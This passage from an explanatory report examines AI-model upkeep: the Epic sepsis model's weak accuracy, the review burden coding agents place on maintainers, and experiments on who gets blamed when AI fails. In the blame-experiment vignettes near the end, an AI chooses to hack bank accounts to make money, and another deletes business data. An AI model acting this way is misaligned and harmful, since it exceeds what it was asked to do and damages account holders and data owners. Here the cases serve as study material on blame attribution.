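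Their main measure was the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while flagging 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if the model alerted them only once per patient. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

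Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair about the alert threshold, which a hospital can set to get fewer alerts or fewer missed cases. But moving the threshold can't change the 0.63, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds. The study covered one hospital system, so it could not show how the model performed elsewhere.

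The pandemic then changed which patients the hospitals were treating. In a separate study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and other colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent in the early weeks, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to illustrate drift. The people receiving the alerts at Michigan could get them stopped, but the insurer's maintainer might not have been able to do the same.

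The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the scores depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on that order may come too late to help.

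Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original model for this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again with Michigan data. When they excluded scores recorded after doctors appeared to have recognised sepsis, the model's accuracy fell to about the level of chance. A small trial in a Cleveland emergency department had a better result. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients to ordinary care, either alone or with the model's warnings shown to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the second group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The hospital had given a pharmacist a part in responding to the alerts, and a poor model may still help if it gets somebody to look at the right patient sooner. Both studies used data from before Epic's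 revision, so neither shows whether the new version is better.

### Who tests and monitors hospital models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got models from their health-record supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had healthier finances or built their own models were more likely to test.

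In the 2024 survey, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI. The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 82 per cent of those hospitals evaluated models for accuracy, and 79 per cent evaluated or monitored them after launch. The two analyses may not count evaluation in the same way, so the rise from 61 to 82 per cent could exaggerate the improvement. The hospitals also reported their own conduct, and one that answered yes could have done monthly checks or a single review.

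Most hospitals gave the job to more than one group, often a committee and department heads. This brings in people who understand the patients, but it can also recreate Bovens's problem of many hands if each group expects another to notice a fault. When a committee finds a fault in a purchased model, it usually has to ask the supplier to fix it.

| | Weather services | Hospitals that buy models |
|---|---|---|
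| Shared metrics | Centres score different models against the same observations | Supplier and hospital may disagree about when sepsis began |
| Time for parallel running | Months, sometimes more than a year | Possible without showing staff the scores, but each hospital has to arrange it |
| Receiver's power to refuse | The receiving office decides, and can stop a launch after approval | The hospital can decline a model or switch it off, but cannot readily change it |
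| Money for maintenance | Plans estimate operating costs but do not guarantee funding | Monitoring competes with other needs in the hospital's budget |

Some of these differences come from how the two fields are organised, and hospitals could copy weather forecasting's better arrangement. ECMWF runs models from Google DeepMind, Huawei, Microsoft and NVIDIA every day and publishes their scores beside those of its own models. A group of hospitals could compare sepsis models in a similar way, if suppliers allowed it and the hospitals agreed on a definition of sepsis.

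Weather forecasts would still be easier to check than sepsis warnings. AIGFS runs four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, and meteorologists can soon check each forecast against the weather at thousands of places. The forecasts also don't affect the weather, whereas a sepsis warning is meant to change what happens to the patient. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics prevent sepsis, the alert may be recorded as a false alarm, so a model that works well can look worse the more staff act on it. Hospitals can avoid this before launch by testing the model without showing staff its alerts, but not once staff rely on it.

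Even weather services get quick feedback only on how a model handles current weather. The July 2018 change to GFS seemed to fix how the model melted snow, but its side effect became clear only when winter arrived.

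## Who bears the cost of AI-written software

NOAA could run one upgrade alongside the old version for 13 months because its developers were not delivering new upgrades every day. An engineer with a coding agent can finish several changes in an afternoon, but someone still has to check each change, fit it into the existing system and repair it if it fails. That work usually requires a person who knows the system well.

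Suppose an engineer at the insurer used to take eight hours to write a change to the claims sorter, and the maintainer took two hours to review it. Each day of the engineer's work created two hours of review for the maintainer. With a coding agent, the engineer can write the same change in one hour. If each review still takes two hours, a day of the engineer's work now creates 16 hours of review.

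The eight hours it took to write a change also discouraged changes of little value. Nobody would have spent a day on an improvement that saves the company two hours of work. When the improvement takes one hour to write, an engineer who gets credit for it gains by writing it, but the company spends three hours, including two on review, to save two. An engineer who also had to do the review would not write it. The maintainer can reject the change, but only after reading enough of it to know that it isn't worth having.

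This argument relies on the assumption that AI greatly reduces the work of writing software without reducing the work of reviewing it. The first part of that assumption is fairly safe, but whether the second holds depends on the tools and who uses them.

### Microsoft's projects after Copilot

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change, and a small group of trusted developers decides whether to accept it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) examined how this arrangement changed in Microsoft's open-source projects after an early AI assistant arrived.

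GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of its assistant Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, so they compared 1,660 Microsoft projects written mainly in the supported languages with 1,095 written mainly in others, such as Java and C++. They chose Microsoft's projects because its employees were among the few people likely to have access. The data covered the year before the launch and the year after.

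Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = (supported languages after − before) − (other languages after − before)

If activity rose by 10 per cent in the supported languages and by 6 per cent in the others, the estimated effect of Copilot would be about 4 per cent. Anything that affected all the languages equally cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Copilot. Xu and colleagues checked this for rework, their measure of technical debt, and found no significant difference in trends before the launch.

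Programmers save their work in units called commits and propose them to a project in a pull request. Xu and colleagues defined rework as the commits an author adds to a pull request after submitting it, usually because a reviewer has asked for changes. They also followed 1,699 individual contributors and classed the quarter with the most commits before the launch as core developers.

| Group | Measure | Estimated effect |
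|---|---|---|
| All projects | Lines of code added | +17.7% |
| All projects | Pull requests | +4.3% |
| All projects | Rework, allowing for the number of pull requests | +2.4% |
| Least active quarter of contributors | Commits | +43.5% |
| Least active quarter of contributors | Pull requests | +17.7% |
| Core developers | Commits | −19% |
| Core developers | Pull requests reviewed | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more code and left experienced developers to review and correct it. This fits the section's argument, but parts of the evidence are weaker than the headline numbers. The 43.5 per cent rise applies only to the least active quarter, who had made few commits to begin with. For all contributors outside the core group, the rise is about 15 per cent, based on the study's main model. Core developers did extra reviewing compared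 with everyone else, but chance alone would produce such a result almost one time in ten.

The extra reviewing probably does not fully explain why core developers made fewer commits. Before Copilot, each made an average of 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. The study estimates that Copilot added about ten reviews a year and removed 164 commits, but ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164 commits. Core developers may have put the same work into fewer, larger commits, since the study found no significant difference between them and other contributors in how their number of pull requests changed. The results are therefore better evidence that Copilot changed who wrote the code than that reviewing left core developers less time for their own work.

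Reviewers have even less protection when strangers can send them work with almost no effort. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data between computers, used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. It ended the bounty in January 2026 because, according to an updated version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, AI-generated reports were taking up its reviewers' attention without giving them anything to act on. A convincing report may take minutes to generate and hours for an expert to rule out. Ending the payments removed an incentive to send false reports, but also to look for real flaws.

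### Studies of newer coding agents

The 2021 version of Copilot was built on GPT-3 and suggested code as a programmer typed. Current agents can take a description of a fault, edit many files, run the tests and submit a pull request themselves. They have spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that about 22 per cent of 128,018 projects on GitHub had used one by February 2026.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or a newer Copilot agent merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Each one also adds code that somebody may have to repair.

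It is difficult to measure whether agents' code needs more repair than other code. One approach is to see how long each line lasts before someone changes it, since a quick change may mean the line was faulty. Previous studies had conflicting results, so Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 open-source projects in 88 ways.

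The researchers also compared human code across projects with code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. A single commit can change hundreds of lines, so the lines in a project are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, they found a difference in how soon code was changed in only three of 22 analyses, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

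That result is evidence against the idea that AI code is generally worse, although code can also last because engineers are afraid to change it. One engineer in the Shankar interviews left old rules in place for roughly that reason.

Rahman and colleagues found that, by every measure they used, people made most of the later changes to agents' code. They cite an earlier study by Sawada and colleagues in which people did about 83 per cent of the maintenance on files that AI had created. However, they also cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which agents made most of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests. These findings could both be true if agents correct their own recent mistakes but leave most of the later upkeep to people.

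*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which four frontier models carried out a second task on top of either an agent's or a person's solution to a first task. Across four benchmarks, the models tended to succeed less often when they built on an agent's code, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of task. Standard measures of maintainability did not explain the gap well. The clearest sign in the code was subtle differences in behavior, which a reviewer could easily miss. The experiment did not test people on the second task, so it shows that agents tend to have more trouble building on agents' code but leaves open whether human maintainers do too.

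Companies should be wary of treating all AI code alike. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differed more from one another than from people.

These results don't settle whether experienced developers now review more code and write less, as Xu and colleagues concluded they did in 2021. The closest recent evidence is a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). In the same survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. Both findings are consistent with work moving from the people who write code to the people responsible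 for it, but they rely on respondents' estimates of their own time.

### Speed, stability and complexity

Extra code can also slow a project down later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change several files at once. The study matched 806 GitHub projects that contained a Cursor settings file with 1,380 similar projects that did not, and again used difference-in-differences. Most of the 806 had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

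In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings of likely faults from code-scanning software rose by an average of 30 per cent, a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42 per cent, and both increases lasted.

Hao He and colleagues found that projects whose code became more complex went on to add less code. This looks like the start of a capability trap, in which a quick gain creates more work later. But they calculate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit, far more than it did. They think many developers probably became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it, which would end the gain even without technical debt.

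The extra warnings arose mostly because Cursor users wrote more code, and larger projects have more warnings whoever writes them. But complexity was still about 9 per cent higher among Cursor users after He and colleagues allowed for the project's size and pace. The tools in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and many of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors. A company with compulsory reviews and a testing team might catch more of the problems, but this would give its reviewers and testers more work.

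Most evidence from companies comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. It measures throughput (how many changes a team delivers and how fast) and instability, which reflects how often those changes fail or need rework. Its 2024 survey linked AI use to lower throughput. In 2025 it linked AI use to higher throughput (RedMonk, 2025), but still to more instability. DORA (2025) suggests that teams had learned to work faster before their testing and release systems could cope.

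DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. It can show that AI use and instability occur together, but not that AI causes the instability, because teams in a hurry may both adopt more AI and test less. DORA has less reason than most to exaggerate the problem, since it is part of Google, which sells AI coding tools.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which builds on the 2025 research, is a guide to calculating whether these tools pay for themselves. It warns companies to expect a temporary fall in productivity, partly because of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. According to InfoQ (2026), its sample calculation includes a loss of $344,000 from extra downtime, because it assumes that the share of changes that fail will rise from 5 to 6 per cent. DORA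 expects companies to replace this assumption with their own figures.

Even a rise this small could matter to a maintainer. A team that made 100 changes a month, with a 5 per cent failure rate, had five failures to repair. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a 24 per cent increase in changes at Microsoft. If the team now makes 124 changes and 6 per cent fail, it has more than seven failures to repair. The maintainer's repairs have risen by nearly half, although the failure rate has risen by only one percentage point. If the rate had stayed at 5 per cent, repairs would still have risen by 24 per cent. The company may be right to accept this in return for the extra features, but the maintainer will need more time or help.

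### Surveys of AI-related outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October 2026 by the trade publication LeadDev, reported that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. The figure came from a survey by Undo, a debugging company, which presumably paid for it. Undo asked 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, all developing critical software on complex codebases. Eighty-one per cent said their organisation had had "a production incident or service outage" linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.

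The survey question covered much more than outages, since a production incident can be a slow page or a wrong number on a screen. Large companies have incidents regularly, and as AI writes more of their code, more of those incidents will involve AI code even if it is as reliable as human code. Suppose a company has five incidents in six months and AI wrote 30 per cent of its software. If AI and human code are equally reliable, the chance that at least one incident involves AI code is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). The 81 per cent in Undo's survey could therefore arise whether AI code is worse than human code, equally good or somewhat better.

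Other companies have published similar figures. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a March 2026 survey of 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States. One in four said AI-generated code had directly caused a complete system outage. This is closer to what the LeadDev headline describes, and the figure is much lower than four in five. In Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), a survey of 200 leaders, respondents said 43 per cent of AI-generated code needed manual debugging in production even after passing tests.

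New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) comes closer to a useful comparison. Most of the technology leaders in its survey rated AI code as better than human code at review, yet 78 per cent reported more incidents once it was in use. If they are right, reviewers are approving code that looks good, and whoever is on call has to deal with its faults. But the increase in incidents could also result from more releases. Qodo, Lightrun and New Relic sell products for checking, debugging or monitoring software, so they, like Undo, benefit if customers worry about AI code.

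The leaders Undo surveyed also estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. An engineer who did not understand the code at launch will have to learn how it works while trying to repair it. Stokel-Walker also reports that 79 per cent of the leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. These are managers' estimates, and the survey has no comparison group of teams without AI.

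Two large failures in November 2026 show how easily people could blame AI for an ordinary fault. Microsoft's online office services failed around the world for about a day on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. The FAA had expanded a new AI planning system across the country only three days earlier, but Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI.

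Both failures followed routine changes. Microsoft's early explanation is that a change exposed a fault introduced by an earlier network upgrade. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router began flooding others with data, and the backup communications ran on the same network. Faster coding would increase the number of routine changes, so a company could have more failures like these even if AI code were no worse than the code it replaces.

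### When AI does the maintenance

Coding agents can write tests, review pull requests and fix bugs as well as add features. In the insurer example, an agent that reduced the maintainer's review from two hours to 15 minutes would bring the maintainer's work back to two hours for each day the engineer works. The original problem would disappear, as long as the shorter review caught as many mistakes.

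Agents can also write mathematical proofs that code has a particular property for every possible input, and another program checks those proofs. If the insurer had a proof that the sorter can never pay more than a policy's limit, the maintainer could rerun the check after each change instead of rereading all the payment code. The proof would not have helped with the new invoice layout, because somebody has to state a property before an agent can prove it.

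There are signs that teams are getting better at handling AI's output. CircleCI, which sells automated code testing, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate on the main version of customers' software had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were fixing failures there sooner. Although CircleCI also sells testing, its evidence is stronger than a survey of opinions because it comes from records of what code did. But most teams were still not delivering faster. On a typical day, they had 40 per cent more test runs on unfinished work than in the first quarter, so a lot of the code that AI had helped them start was still unfinished.

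Spotify has treated the extra maintenance as part of using AI. Its monthly code changes more than doubled, and in response it changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo bad releases, and automated some maintenance, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). A company that does this handles at least some of the upkeep in advance instead of leaving it all to whoever responds to alerts.

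Automation does not always save the reviewer's time. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a study in which automated code review increased the average time needed to close a pull request. In other studies it cites, the tests that agents submitted with their code were often insufficient, and agents abandoned pull requests after people gave them subjective feedback. In Undo's survey, 93 per cent of leaders said that an AI tool had at some point led their engineers to the wrong cause of a fault. A wrong diagnosis is particularly harmful during an outage, when the maintainer may spend an hour repairing something that works.

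AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure counts changes, not hours, so the human's part could range from a one-line instruction to a week of joint work. Agents could handle the remaining changes, roughly one in eight, alone, and a company might reasonably start by giving them dull upkeep such as updating old libraries.

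Engineers may neglect upkeep even when it requires little work with an agent's help. An engineer whose promotion depends on launches may have the agent build another feature instead of testing the existing ones, for the reasons that Holmström and Milgrom gave.

The engineer also remains answerable for the result. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares the writings of four expert early users in 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026. Agents were doing much more of the work by 2026, but people were still accountable for it. A maintainer may therefore have to explain a failure in code that one agent wrote, another reviewed and no colleague has read closely.

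## Whom people blame when an AI system fails

When an AI system fails, people could blame the AI, the company that sold it or the manager who approved the launch, rather than the maintainer who has to explain the failure. The third of the four claims about builders and maintainers is that people will blame whoever was running the system, even if that person did little to cause the failure. Studies of famous accidents support this claim, but the experimental evidence is more complicated.

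### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, which seems faultless because the nearest human takes the blame for something they had limited control over. This can happen without anyone intending it.

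One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water. They turned off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

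Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the plant's managers had known about the trouble with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. The plant's designers had also not given the operators the instruments they needed.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The correct response was to push the nose down, but the stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the reading as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose.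 Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

American news coverage focused on the pilots, although the French investigators had also described problems with training and with the plane's warnings. Elish argues that certification rules encourage people to blame pilots. Under these rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot then fails to regain control, the fault can only be the pilot's.

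Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians could tell something was wrong only if a patient complained of pain, and the machine had clearly not worked as intended. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely publicised accidents in which the technology seems to have worked as intended.

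These conditions matter because many AI failures are silent. A model that misjudges insurance claims for seven months is more like the Therac-25 than a plane crash. Elish's account therefore predicts that people will blame its maintainer less than they would blame an engineer whose mistake during a night-time outage takes down a whole website.

Elish selected her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often people blame operators for more than they controlled. Testing the theory properly would require estimating how much control each person had in a large set of accidents and comparing this with the blame they received. If operators' blame usually matched their control, the theory would be wrong. It would also be doubtful if people blamed the operators of unautomated machines just as excessively, because automation would then not explain the excess blame.

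### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

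The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so the system relied on Vasquez to act. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

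The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system, but also that Uber had made such a failure more likely and more dangerous. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely checked whether they were paying attention. The board attributed Uber's poor oversight to an inadequate safety culture. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

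Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In September 2020, they charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

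Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber could have expected such distraction from any operator it left alone with the system. Vasquez did something wrong, but she was the only person punished criminally for a crash that many people's decisions had made more likely.

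The evidence for the third claim is therefore mixed in this case. The investigators examined the company's decisions thoroughly, but the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. By Bovens's test, the inquiry provided an explanation but no consequences, and the court that could impose consequences dealt only with the operator.

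### Less credit, the same blame

A person who uses AI may also lose credit when things go well. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice, but can deserve blame for a bad result merely because they were careless. AI reduces the effort and skill a task requires, so its user deserves less credit, but the user must still check the output.

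Porsdam Mann and colleagues think this could create "achievement gaps" at work, as people who used to earn recognition for their own writing start supervising or maintaining an AI that writes. An engineer who reviews a coding agent's changes could similarly get little credit when the software works, because the agent seems to have done the work, but be blamed for missing the problem when it fails.

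This argument is about what people deserve, and others might not judge them that way. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people do judge, with 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard chatbot, or with one trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

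The table shows how the ratings changed when Robin used a standard chatbot instead of no AI. The effect size, Cohen's d, measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7 points (d = 0.96) | +5.5 points (not significant) |
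| United Kingdom | −18.5 points (d = 0.74) | +11.4 points (d = 0.67) |
| China | −11.8 points (d = 0.59) | −3.1 points (not significant) |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore. In the other three countries, Robin received less credit when he or she used the chatbot but no less blame, as the theory predicts, and British participants blamed Robin more for using it. But participants everywhere gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one, even when Robin had used no AI. The two ratings are hard to compare directly, but AI may be increasing an imbalance that already exists.

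Robin did not get significantly less credit when using a chatbot trained on Robin's own writing than when using no AI. People apparently counted the effort Robin had put in earlier. If the same is true at work, the builder of an AI tool may keep the credit for what it produces, while the colleague who operates it gets little. Earp and colleagues did not test this, or whether Robin would have earned more credit by checking the post carefully.

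### Whether blaming the machine protects people

A company would benefit if people blamed its AI instead of its managers, but *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that they mostly did not. Across three studies, a total of 1,153 people in the United States read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or marked a seriously ill patient as not a priority for a hospital. They then rated separately how much blame the AI, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

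The developer and the organisation both got a lot of blame, but for different reasons. When the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the applicant being a woman, blame rose most for the developer. The reason the AI gave accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in developer blame in the first study, and for 6 to 7 per cent in the other two after allowing for other factors. When the patient died instead of receiving treatment, blame rose most for the hospital. Whether the patient died accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in the hospital's blame and 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in the developer's.

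Participants who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, and blamed the organisation about as much. The two hospital studies showed a small sign of the opposite, as people who explained their view of the AI without mentioning any humans blamed the hospital a little less. Overall, Lima and colleagues concluded that blaming the AI had not shifted blame away from its developer.

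In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a different result with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two stories of accidental harm and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

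Three participants originally gave the same answer to a story about a leaked manuscript, but revised it differently:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Revised: company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Revised: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Revised: victim and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

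If the company ought to answer for everything its AI does, only the first revision is right. By that standard, some of the AI's fault moved to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. If a proportional increase is acceptable, the figure falls to 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively spared the company, because a proportional increase may be just arithmetic. The experiment also did not test removing a human from the list, so people might redistribute a bankrupt contractor's fault in the same way.

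One of the stories resembles a maintainer's situation. An AI system deletes business data, and the victim is the man who managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they gave him 41 per cent of the fault on average. This is less than the roughly 50 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues had written the story to suggest, so it does not show that people blame such a person too much.

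The two studies conflict partly because they asked about blame in different ways. Lima and colleagues used separate scales, so participants could blame the AI without blaming the developer any less. The mock jurors had to divide 100 per cent of the fault, so any share they gave the AI left less for everyone else. Courts sometimes divide fault this way, but a manager deciding whom to reprimand after an outage does not have to.

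### How the story changes the answer

Blame also depends on the events in the story. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five experiments that varied these events. The participants were British and American, with 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a person asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

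| Who made the choice | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the harmful method. In the first row, the gap was large (0.96 standard deviations) even though the AI carried out the hacking. Whether the AI also chose the goal made little difference. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, the person's blame rating was about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

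Earlier studies disagree about whether people blame humans or machines more, partly because they made different comparisons. Some compared a person and a machine doing the same thing, while others compared a person and a machine that had contributed to one accident in different ways. Even studies of self-driving cars disagree. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the car less than the human when both made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more.

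Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had not run security tests before releasing the system. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the harm. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same.

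These results suggest that blame depends heavily on where an account of a failure begins and whom it mentions. If an account of the insurer's failure begins with the maintainer muting a noisy alert, the maintainer seems to have made the harmful choice. If it begins with the operating officer setting a launch date before anyone had tested the sorter on real claims, readers will probably blame the officer more and the maintainer less. A company that wants to be fair to its maintainers should be careful about who writes the account, especially if the likely author approved the launch.

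### Delegating the decision

The operating officer could also avoid blame by letting someone else decide whether to launch. The economists Bartling and Fischbacher tested this tactic with real money in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In each group of four, a decision-maker could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split, with nine points each for the decision-maker and a second player and one each for the other two. The decision-maker could also leave the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the two players disadvantaged by the unfair split could pay to take points from the others.

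The losers mainly punished whoever chose the unfair split, whether that was the decision-maker or the second player to whom the decision-maker had delegated the choice. Decision-makers seem to have anticipated this, because they delegated much more often when the losers could punish people than when they could not.

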